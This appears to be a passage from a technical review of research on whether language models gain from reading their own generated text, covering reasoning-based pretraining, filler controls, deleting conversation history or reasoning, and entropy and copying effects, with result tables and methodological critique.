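| Model | Without RLP | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| The same, after post-training | 39.3 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
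| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8 | – | 61.3 |
| The same, after post-training | 65.3 | – | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 60.7 | – | 65.0 |

(The averages for the 1.7B model seem to divide the sum of five mathematics scores by six. Corrected, the first row would be 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1, which hardly changes the gaps.)

Most of RLP's advantage over continued pretraining in the first row comes from science. On mathematics, the two methods are about a point apart. On MMLU, continued pretraining lowered the score from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%.

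The Nemotron model gained 18.5 points from RLP on only 250 million tokens of text, and its MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 78.8%. It is very unlikely to have learned that many new facts from so little text. More likely, it learned to reason before answering, or to answer in the expected form. Its lead shrank to 2.8 points after post-training, which teaches much the same skills.

RLP uses far more compute per document than ordinary pretraining, because the model writes 16 thoughts. To check whether the extra training compute explains the gain, Hatamizadeh and colleagues matched it by giving continued pretraining 35 times as much text. The 1.7B model started at 34.2% in this comparison. Continued pretraining raised its score to 35.0% with 170 million tokens and to 38.0% with 6 billion, while RLP raised it to 43.4% with 170 million. (An appendix passage gives 35.6% for the 6-billion-token model,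 but the main table lists that score for a different run.) The match favours continued pretraining, because it treats generating a token as using as much compute as training on one, although generating takes only about a third of the operations.

They also compared RLP with *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), in which the model reasons, guesses the next token, and is rewarded only if the guess is right. If a thought raises the correct token's probability from 0.20 to 0.35, a single guess is a noisy measure of that change, whereas the log-probability shows it immediately. When both methods trained on the same number of target tokens, RLP scored 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 35.7%.

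### Reward designs of 2026

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) drops the baseline and rewards the log-probability of a reference answer after the thought. This ranks thoughts about the same question exactly as the gain would. The method also trains the model directly on the reference answer, so the model learns to use its thoughts as well as to write them. The logarithm matters for hard questions, where a rise in the answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand is tiny in absolute terms but adds 4.6 nats to the reward.

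Other methods have replaced this measure. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model on web text with thoughts inserted by a teacher model, then uses reinforcement learning to favour thoughts that lead to good continuations. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) reinforces a model's successful responses but removes the question from the update, on the grounds that making a response more likely by itself also tends to make it more likely after the question. None of these changes helps separate the effect of reading a thought from the effect of computing for longer.

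### Equal compute in training and equal compute at test

Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave the two models about the same training compute. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding how to spend a training budget, and RLP does well in it. But it doesn't show why thoughts help, because it doesn't control for inference compute, the computation each model uses when it answers. An experimenter has to match inference compute to find out why.

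Neither RLP nor Quiet-STaR replaced the thoughts with filler or pause tokens. Quiet-STaR adjusted some of its plots for the number of tokens used in training, but its comparison model got no extra positions at test time.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP reduced the 1.7B model's average surprise on Wikipedia text from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token. They don't make clear whether the model wrote thoughts before these predictions, so the reduction of 0.27 nats may include the benefit of the thoughts or may come only from how training changed the weights.

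Removing the thoughts at test time is one way to equalise inference compute. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it predicts the next token without generating a thought first. Any gain over an ordinary model of the same size comes from better weights, since the model has no thought to condition on and does no extra computation.

Measuring the value of the thought itself requires keeping it and giving the other prediction filler of the same length. If $f$ is filler with as many tokens as $z$, the usual gain splits into two parts:

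$$\underbrace{\log p(x\mid c,f)-\log p(x\mid c)}_{\text{compute gain}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p(x\mid c,z)-\log p(x\mid c,f)}_{\text{conditioning gain}}.$$

The second part is the missing comparison. In the example at the start, a thought raised the probability of the correct token from 0.20 to 0.35. If filler alone raised it to 0.25, the compute gain would be 0.22 nats and the conditioning gain 0.34 nats. As with accuracy, unfamiliar filler would distort the split. If it lowered the probability to 0.10, the compute gain would be −0.69 nats and the conditioning gain 1.25 nats.

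A fair test would therefore need a model trained to use filler in ordinary text, and *Catch Your Breath* (2025) studies this kind of training with pause tokens. Thoughts taken from other documents would be another useful control, because they are familiar kinds of text for the model but unrelated to the passage. Quiet-STaR already writes a thought after every token, so swapping thoughts between documents would take little extra work.

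Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, come closer by including a thought in both terms. They hide the question once the model has written its reasoning, so that the answer has to come from the reasoning alone. Their reward is

$$\ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer}\mid z)-\ln \pi'(\text{answer}\mid z'),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi'$ is the same model before training, and $z$ and $z'$ are their respective thoughts. Both thoughts have the same maximum length, so extra positions explain little of the difference. But the second thought is also real reasoning, and a different set of weights reads it. The reward therefore measures how much training improved the writing and reading of thoughts, which may be much less than the full value of their content.

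Even well-trained filler would not provide as many sequential steps of computation as a written thought. Looped models such as Huginn could add those steps without text, and *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pretraining to such models. To measure how much of the gain needs words, one could compare the log-probability of the same next token after more loops and after a written thought, using the same number of sequential steps for both.

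## Deleting earlier answers and earlier reasoning from long exchanges

A model's earlier answers in a long conversation and the beginning of a long reasoning trace stay in the context, so the model can use them in much later predictions. A deletion test removes some of this text and measures how the model's later output changes.

Deleting a passage also deletes the keys and values at its positions, including any results that the model computed there but did not write down. The keys and values at later positions depend on the deleted ones, so the experimenter has to recompute them from the remaining text. After that, the computation done during the passage can help only through the remaining text, such as a result the model repeated later or a user's reply to the passage.

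If a model does equally well without a passage, it needed neither the words nor the hidden results. If it does worse, deletion can't show which of the two it needed. If it does better, the passage was hurting performance, either through its content or by making the input longer. Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length can help to distinguish the effect of content from that of length.

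### Real conversations with less history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real chatbot conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections. They had four models write new replies to the users' messages from the second round on, with different amounts of history. The models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one the same model wrote with the full history, and picked a winner or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

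The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history as with all of it.

| History the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 | 4 |
| Only the previous message and its answer | 3 | 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each answer | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here, because it includes cases where the full history won more often, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Still, summaries often beat the full history while using roughly an eighth of the context. Leaving out the answers lowered quality modestly, and deleting everything lowered it a lot.

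Summaries seem to help by giving the model less to repeat. They made replies about 25% shorter. In one conversation, the user asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, and later for a different function that works on a single text. The model wrote the second function when given summaries, but when given the full history it only rewrote the first.

Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on and capped its output at 1,024 tokens, so shorter replies were also less likely to be cut off. The judge noted that some of its replies stopped in the middle of a sentence or a derivation. Any history that led to shorter replies would have helped the model for that reason alone.

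How much a model's history matters also depends on what people ask. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that make sense on their own, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". An earlier answer can hardly improve the reply to such a request, so including these turns brings the average difference closer to zero. The other messages were follow-ups, and about half of those contained specific feedback.

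Huang and colleagues analyzed new requests and follow-ups separately for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models that did worse overall without the earlier answers. On new requests, replies written with and without the earlier answers did about equally well. On follow-ups, replies written without them won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. These rates are higher than one might expect, probably because some follow-ups don't depend on the earlier answer. For example, a model asked for the code in Python instead of Java can start again from the original request. It does need the earlier answer when a user writes that the second reference isn't working.

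### Stored answers and the model's own

Despite the paper's title, the history in the main test contained answers stored in the datasets, which came from GPT-4 and other commercial models rather than the models being tested. The results in the table therefore show how much a model benefits from an assistant's earlier answers, not whether it benefits from having written them.

Huang and colleagues also ran a test that put each model's own replies back into its context. This test had no summary condition. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better replies with the full history. The DeepSeek-trained Llama and GPT-OSS-20B did better without their earlier answers, although the full history had been about equal or somewhat better for both in the earlier test with stored answers.

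The simplest explanation is that the stored answers were better than what these smaller models write. But the tested model's own answers may also have been less useful, whatever their quality, because the users were replying to the stored answers. When a user complains about "the second one", for example, the tested model may have written a different list or no list. The result for the Llama model also depends on what the judge saw, because the full history did slightly better on quality when the judge saw only the final answers and not the thinking.

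### Mistakes that carry over

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for cases where a model copies something harmful from its earlier answers. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions. The user then asked for t-SNE, a different method, and the model kept a distance setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug in the t-SNE code. Without the earlier code in its context, the model used standard settings.

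Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). To check whether long inputs cause such faults regardless of content, Huang and colleagues replaced all earlier answers with Wikipedia text or unrelated code of the same length. GPT-5.2 then wrote new versions of the 96 replies that had the three most common faults, and Claude flagged none of the new versions.

That result is weaker than it seems. Claude looked for things carried over from earlier answers, and random Wikipedia passages contain little that could plausibly carry over. The test also covered only replies that Claude had flagged, and some of those would probably have been fine on a second attempt even with the original history.

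Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured something broader, namely how often a behaviour in one reply recurs in the next. They looked at wrong answers, refusals and sycophancy, which means going along with whatever the user suggests. Writing + for a reply that shows the behaviour and − for one that doesn't, they computed

$$T = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -),$$

where each term is the chance that the next reply is of the same kind as the last. If replies don't depend on the previous one, $T$ is exactly 1. A model that refuses 70% of requests whatever came before has $T = 0.7 + 0.3$. Across three open models and six datasets, the average was 1.31.

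However, Simhi and colleagues had arranged the questions so that each one resembled the one before. A model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next one too, even if it can't see its earlier refusal. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They take this to mean that history influences the model only when the topic is coherent, but the similarity between questions could also have caused most of the persistence.

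They ran a better test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the question fixed and comparing conversations in which the previous reply showed the behaviour with those in which it did not. The right-hand column is the sum of the two probabilities they report.

| Behaviour and dataset | $T$, similar questions in a row (three models) | $T$, same question (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
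| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

With the question fixed, the average falls to 1.10. The two columns cover different models, so the control may not account for the whole drop. But the questions probably account for much of the original figure, especially for refusals. The remaining effect for wrong answers is tiny, which suggests that one wrong trivia answer does little to cause the next.

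Simhi and colleagues also compared the model's average internal vectors for replies with and without each behaviour. The angle between the two averages was larger where persistence was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.78, and they describe the model as geometrically trapped. But when they shuffled the questions, persistence fell while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle isn't enough to keep a model in a behaviour.

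Huang and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, as evidence that larger models rely on their own mistakes at least as much as smaller models do.

### Conversations that go wrong early

Early mistakes should matter more when a whole conversation is about one task than when it is a series of trivia questions that don't build on one another. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school mathematics. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

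In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get 3 hours. The correct answer is 5, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour.

Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original score when all the pieces arrived in one message, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and found that most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. The score near the top of the range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

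They blame this partly on models proposing a complete answer too early and then relying on it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, so thinking before each reply did not prevent the harm from earlier replies. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that the user had never stated.

One of their attempted remedies also serves as a deletion test. After the last piece, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a final message. That message contained everything the model needed, as when all the pieces arrive together, so the main difference was the conversation before it. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

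| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o 14 points lower with the earlier conversation in context, even though the final message contained the whole task. This is fairly strong evidence that the earlier turns hurt performance. It doesn't show that the model's own replies were responsible, because the earlier turns also include the user's messages and make the input longer.

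For 103 of the mathematics problems given in pieces, Huang and colleagues removed the models' replies but kept the user's messages, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the problems that were now answered correctly, the model had originally invented a detail or wrongly concluded that the problem was impossible, and had stuck to that in later turns.

### Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged"

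Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, also controlled for length. They used almost the same tasks and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. These models also did worse when they received the task in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 for Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, the smallest of the five models.

Li and colleagues replaced every reply except the last in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, so the models' earlier replies had slightly lowered the scores of their final answers on average.

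The small average combines large gains and large losses. The score rose by 0.223 on tasks that require correct function calls. It fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because a model can build on an early draft of a program. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies, while the other four models' scores rose. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, the replacement corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

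To find out whether the shorter input explained the gain, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. They compared the versions on 264 conversations:

| Comparison | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" once, against the original replies | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
| "Acknowledged" repeated, against the original replies | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |
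| Repeated, against once | −0.001 | −0.039 to 0.035 |

These comparisons approximate the two gains defined at the beginning. The repeated word is filler of matched length, so the last row is roughly a compute gain, and it is about zero. The second row, with its sign reversed, gives a conditioning gain of −0.068, which means that the models did worse on average in these conversations when their own earlier replies were in the context.

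A compute gain of zero is what one would expect here. The filler comes before the user's last message, so the model cannot use it to work on the complete task. Brauer and colleagues likewise found that filler placed before a question didn't help. (A long run of one repeated word is also strange input, and it matches the original only in the number of words, not in tokens.)

Li and colleagues then looked for the replies that lowered the models' scores. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done well when given the complete instruction but worse when given it in pieces. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Among the 157 conversations scored as either right or wrong, 48.4% went from failure to success at least once.

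Chance could produce similar figures, so they may not mean that most failures go back to a specific bad reply. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, which gave the model about six new attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success whichever reply was replaced, 47% of conversations would contain at least one success. Li and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable token, which limits such variation but doesn't remove it. Laban and Hayashi still found a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs at that setting. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

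The average over all 2,973 conversations does not have this problem because it also counts successes that turned into failures. It is still limited because the simulated user wrote its messages in response to the original replies. A user who had seen only "Acknowledged" might have explained more.

### Deleting reasoning every few thousand tokens

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Markovian Thinker* that a model can lose most of a long reasoning trace and still reason about as well, as long as it keeps the most recent part. We might expect deleting reasoning to do more damage than deleting earlier answers, because the reasoning is there for the model to use, while answers are usually meant for the user.

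Their aim was to make long reasoning cheaper, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. Their method, Delethink, works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the question $q$ as usual for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software deletes everything except the question and the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning. (It also keeps the first 100 tokens, which may contain a plan.)
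3. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 new tokens, and the deletion repeats.

If $y_{l-1}$ is the text of the previous stretch and $m$ the number of tokens that the model keeps, the input to stretch $l$ is

$$x_l = q \oplus y_{l-1}[-m:],$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts and $[-m:]$ means the last $m$ tokens. With five stretches, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens without ever having more than 8,000 in its context besides the question.

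At each deletion, the software also clears the KV cache and computes new keys and values for the 4,000 tokens that remain. This makes the test clean, because only the remaining words carry over, without any of the earlier cached computation.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this way and compared it with the same model trained to write 24,000 tokens without deletion. The model with deletion did better on three mathematics competitions, and it matched the other model or did slightly better on science questions and programming. A model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and no deletion scored 5.5 points lower than the one with deletion. So the model with deletion gained from reasoning for longer than 8,000 tokens, although it could never read more than 8,000 at once.

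Regular deletion did not destroy much of the gain, as it should have if the computation from the extra tokens had accumulated in hidden results across the trace. This suggests that long reasoning improves the answer mostly through text the model has written recently.

Part of this gain may come from having more tokens in which to finish. A model that hits an 8,000-token limit may not have reached an answer yet. Even a model that discarded all its reasoning and started again every few thousand tokens would have more chances to finish within 24,000. A run that keeps no reasoning between stretches would show how much of the gain comes from these extra chances.

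Runs with shorter stretches suggest that the retained text matters. The total stayed at about 24,000 tokens, but the model worked in stretches of 4,000 or 2,000 tokens and kept half of each. It did only slightly worse with 4,000-token stretches, but with 2,000-token stretches it started from a much lower score and stayed below the other runs even though training improved it.

Larger models can work this way without training. With stretches of 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B matched its normal accuracy and GPT-OSS-120B came close, while stretches of 8,000 lowered accuracy for both. By majority vote on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 questions with deletion and 159 without, and Qwen3-30B solved 138 either way. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because nothing is deleted when a model finishes its reasoning within 16,000 tokens.

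On the mathematics competitions, the small model with deletion also kept improving with limits of up to 128,000 tokens, far more than it could write in training. The models without deletion stopped improving at about the length they had trained on. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the untrained model. They suggest that a model is slower to stop when its context doesn't show how much it has written. If so, part of the gain from deletion comes from making the model continue, not from removing bad text.

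The method should fail when the model needs more information from earlier text than the last few thousand tokens can hold. Aghajohari and colleagues tested it on crossword puzzles, which require the model to keep track of every word it has filled in. The untrained models remained competitive, but the method's limits began to appear.

A model can also write a summary and continue from that, instead of keeping the last few thousand tokens. InftyThink does this, and *InftyThink+* (2026) extends it with reinforcement learning. In both methods, the model has to write down whatever it will need later.

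### Why agents may need their earlier reasoning

An agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools, such as file search or code execution, and reading the results. A long task can take hundreds of steps, so developers have to decide what to keep. Huang and colleagues list Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that already discard tool outputs and reasoning, or summarise the early part of a session. Results from chat don't reliably predict how much this harms an agent's performance.

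Hardly any agent steps are self-contained, whereas a third of the chat messages were. In chat, the next input comes from a person, who usually mentions what matters. The user who asked for t-SNE did not need the model to remember why it had chosen UMAP. After a tool call, the next input might be an error message or 300 lines of a file, without the agent's reasons for opening that file, the causes of the bug it had already ruled out, or what it planned to do next. If these were recorded only in the reasoning, and the reasoning is deleted, the agent has to work them out again or guess.

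Tool results also add information that was not in the prompt. If an agent reads a long log and notes the one line that matters, it can safely delete the log as long as it keeps the note. If it deletes both, it can't recover the line by reasoning and has to run the tool again.

The experiments above provide weak evidence for this. Replacing earlier replies lowered scores on code, where later work builds on earlier work, and a method that keeps only recent reasoning had difficulty with crosswords. But an agent that keeps its reasoning also keeps any mistakes in it. If it wrongly decides early on that a bug is in a particular file, that conclusion stays in the context, as a premature answer does in Laban and Hayashi's conversations.

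Training complicates any comparison between agents that keep their reasoning and agents that lose it. A model that always had its earlier reasoning during training may do badly without it, even if a model trained to write good notes could do the task. A drop in score would then partly reflect the unfamiliar input, as it would when an experimenter empties a model's thinking blocks. A fairer test would keep every tool call and result, and compare the agent's own reasoning with a short summary and with filler of the same length, using models trained on each.

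## A model's own text compared with text by others

An agent that keeps its own reasoning could instead work from a summary or another model's solution. A model's internal state depends only on the tokens, so its own text can have an advantage over text by others only if the wording suits the model better. There is good evidence that models become more confident after reading their own text, but much less evidence that they predict better.

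### Lower entropy after a model's own words

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log p(w),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69 nats.

In May 2026, researchers reported an experiment in which five models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?" Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. This can't be only because some models write plainer text, since plainer text would lower every model's entropy, and each model had its lowest entropy on a different set of replies.

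The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in models with about 70 billion. A base model, which has only learned to predict general text, did not show it, so the effect must come from later training. OLMo-3, an open model with saved copies from each stage of training, showed some of the effect after supervised fine-tuning on example replies and training on pairs of better and worse replies. This surprised the researchers, since neither method trains a model on replies it has just written. They suggest that training makes a model more confident about replies in general, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still.

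The researchers also report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. This figure seems to come from comparing a model's replies with text of a different kind, such as web pages or users' messages, so it would also reflect differences between kinds of writing. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats better measures the effect of authorship because it comes from different chatbots' replies to the same prompts.

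### How surprising words raise the entropy

A model may be more confident after its own text simply because that text contains few surprises. The surprise of a token is $S=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. Other writers more often choose tokens that the model gave a low probability.

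The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-70B by changing one token at a time. They took a fixed text, recorded the entropy $H$, added a single token, and recorded the new entropy $H'$. They repeated this with tokens from 20 different ranks, from the most probable to quite unlikely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

The slope $a$ was similar for chat prompts, web text, and the base model reading the same web text. In all three, a token more surprising than expected raised the entropy of the next prediction. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for web text and strongly negative for chat, so in chat the entropy fell even after a token no more surprising than expected. However, all the chat measurements came from the start of a reply, where one word can determine much of what follows.

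To test whether an internal signal for surprise causes the change, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors at each level of surprise. They then pushed the vectors in the first 40 layers towards one of these averages without changing the text. Output entropy rose when they pushed towards high surprise and fell when they pushed towards low surprise. The model also has an internal signal for entropy, but pushing on it changed the output by no more than 0.06 nats. The surprise signal therefore affects how confident the model is, and at least part of the benefit of the model's own text doesn't depend on recognizing who wrote it.

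A model's own words can also raise its entropy when they are placed after a different prompt. The researchers asked the model to describe haggis, then used the first few words of its reply to begin its reply to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over the next 300 or so tokens, entropy was higher than when the same words followed the haggis request, and the same happened with all eight topics they tried. The chat model had apparently settled on a food before its first word, and the inserted words conflicted with that choice. In the base model, which had made no such choice, entropy was lower when the words followed the general request. Text suits a model because it continues what the model was about to write, which text the model wrote for another prompt may not do.

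A different test is to ask a model whether it wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models were asked which of them had written a text, and they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model claimed its own replies with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed human writing. The same model had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but correctly denied writing them. Memorised text also has low entropy, so low entropy doesn't identify a model's own text.

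### Why lower entropy is not higher accuracy

The formula for entropy contains the model's probabilities and nothing about which token is correct. In an invented example, a model has to choose between two answers, first without and then with some extra text:

| Invented figures | Right answer | Wrong answer | Entropy (nats) | Surprise at the right answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
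| With the text | 5% | 95% | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The text makes the model much more confident and much less accurate. The 20 prompts in the experiment above had no answer key, so the researchers could see the rise in confidence but not the drop in accuracy.

If a model were scored on how well it predicts its own continuation, the score would rise whenever the model became more confident, whether or not it was right, because the average surprise of tokens sampled from a model equals its entropy. Such a score therefore doesn't show whether generated tokens improve later predictions. The log-probability gains described earlier avoid this problem because they are measured on the real next word of a text that someone else wrote.

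### Copying from the context

A model can become more confident simply by copying. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal Is in the Steps*, give an example from a mathematics solution that states the result 177 three times. They recorded the probability of the last digit each time:

| Where 177 appears | Probability of the last 7 |
|---|---|
| First calculation | 16.0% |
| Verification | 90.4% |
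| Final answer | 99.99% |

They attribute the rise to copying rather than to growing certainty that the calculation was correct. That is surely true of the final answer. It is less clearly true of the verification, because a model that redid the calculation and got the same result would have some reason to be more confident.

The second example removes this doubt with a false statement, "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3". The model gave the first "3" a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%, though the text before the second "3" almost certainly provided no new evidence that the sum was 3.

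To measure the effect over whole solutions, Just and colleagues compared the probability of each token given everything before it with its probability given only the question $x$ and the last $k$ tokens:

$$\text{Gap}(t)=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{t-k:t-1},x).$$

They used about 800 solutions from each of three reasoning models. The gap was 0.7 to 0.85 nats in the first tenth of a solution and grew by 0.1 to almost 0.3 nats by the last tenth. They interpret the growth as copying, but a later step may also be easier to predict because it properly uses an earlier result, and the gap includes both effects. Most of the gap is also present from the start, when there is little to copy.

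These solutions were useful as training data for smaller models, but the model's confidence was a poor guide to choosing among several correct solutions to the same problem. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 63.2% on mathematics tests after training on the solutions to which it gave the highest overall probability, compared with 65.1% after training on randomly chosen ones. It averaged 72.6% after training on solutions whose steps were likely given only the few steps before them.

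Copying does not depend on who wrote the text, since the model that assigned the probabilities had not written these solutions. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied the same tendency with short statements. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to words that already appear in its context, whether or not they are relevant. If the prompt contains "Paris is part of France" followed by a question about which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes more likely to produce the sentence about Paris.

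For a context sentence $c$ with tokens $c_1,\dots,c_{|c|}$ and a question $q$, their measure is

$$\mathcal E=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log p(c_i\mid c,q,c_{<i})-\log p(c_i\mid q,c_{<i})\Big].$$

The effect is the average gain per token in the log-probability of repeating the sentence. It was positive across 26 models, even for false statements such as "Tokyo is part of France". On questions about facts, six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 2.02 nats, so each token of the sentence became about seven and a half times as likely on average. Larger models were somewhat less affected. In the Qwen3 family, the effect on a set of opinion questions fell from 3.91 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion.

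Much of the copying goes through a few attention heads, the separate attention computations that run side by side within each layer. Switching off these heads, 2 to 4% of the total, cut the effect from 2.02 to 1.11 nats, while switching off the same number at random barely changed it. With the copying heads off, accuracy after an unrelated statement rose from 60.7 to 64.5%, so some of the wrong answers came from copying.

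### Putting a model's own answer back in its context

Liu and Chu also tested the model's own text against an answer key. They recorded each model's answer to a question, placed it in the context and asked the question again. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the base and chat versions of three models. The true statement is unrelated to the question, like the one about Paris, and the false statement gives a wrong answer to it.

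| Text before the question | Gemma base | Gemma chat | Llama base | Llama chat | Mistral base | Mistral chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| The model's own answer | 57.6 | 53.2 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 69.0 | 82.8 |
| True statement | 7.6 | 74.3 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 54.4 | 81.4 |
| False statement | 29.3 | 69.0 | 22.4 | 55.3 | 38.1 | 64.6 |

With the model's own answer in the context, average accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from the chat version of Gemma. The other five models changed by between −4.0 and +2.1 points and gained 0.4 points on average, which is well within the error for about 300 questions. Their accuracy stayed roughly the same, as it would if each model simply repeated its first answer.

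The model's own answers did much less harm than the statements by others, which averaged 55.9% when true and 46.5% when false. But this is not evidence that the model benefits from having written the text itself, because its own answer was about the right subject and usually correct, whereas the other statements were irrelevant or wrong. A correct answer written by another model might have helped more than any of these.

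The opinion questions show more clearly how a model's own text can make it consistent without making it right. When a model had first given an answer closer to the supporting side, it took that side again 94.4% of the time with its own answer in the context, and 82.1% of the time with a ready-made statement for that side. These questions have no correct answer, so the higher figure can only mean that the model was more consistent.

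### A human text that was not written to follow

Generated text is always followed by more text that the same model writes to fit it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, broke this link. They let a model continue a human text for 32 tokens, then brought back the original human text from the point where it would have been:

1. Take a web page and choose a stretch of 32 tokens.
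2. Have GPT-2-medium write 32 tokens to replace it. The model sees up to 512 tokens before the stretch and nothing after it.
3. Keep the human text that follows exactly as it was.
4. Measure how surprising the same model finds the first human token after the stretch, and compare this with its surprise after the original text.

If $b$ is the text before the stretch, $o$ the original 32 tokens, $g$ their replacement and $h$ the next human token, the added surprise is

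$$\log p(h\mid b,o)-\log p(h\mid b,g).$$

They averaged this over 20,000 places and ran the same test with random tokens. The figures are in nats.

| What replaces the 32 human tokens | Average surprise of the replacement | Added surprise at the next human token |
|---|---|---|
| Text sampled from the model's full probabilities | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| The model's most probable token each time | 1.2 | 9.6 |
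| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |

The more predictable the generated text was, the worse the model predicted what came next. Even random tokens harmed its predictions less than its own text did.

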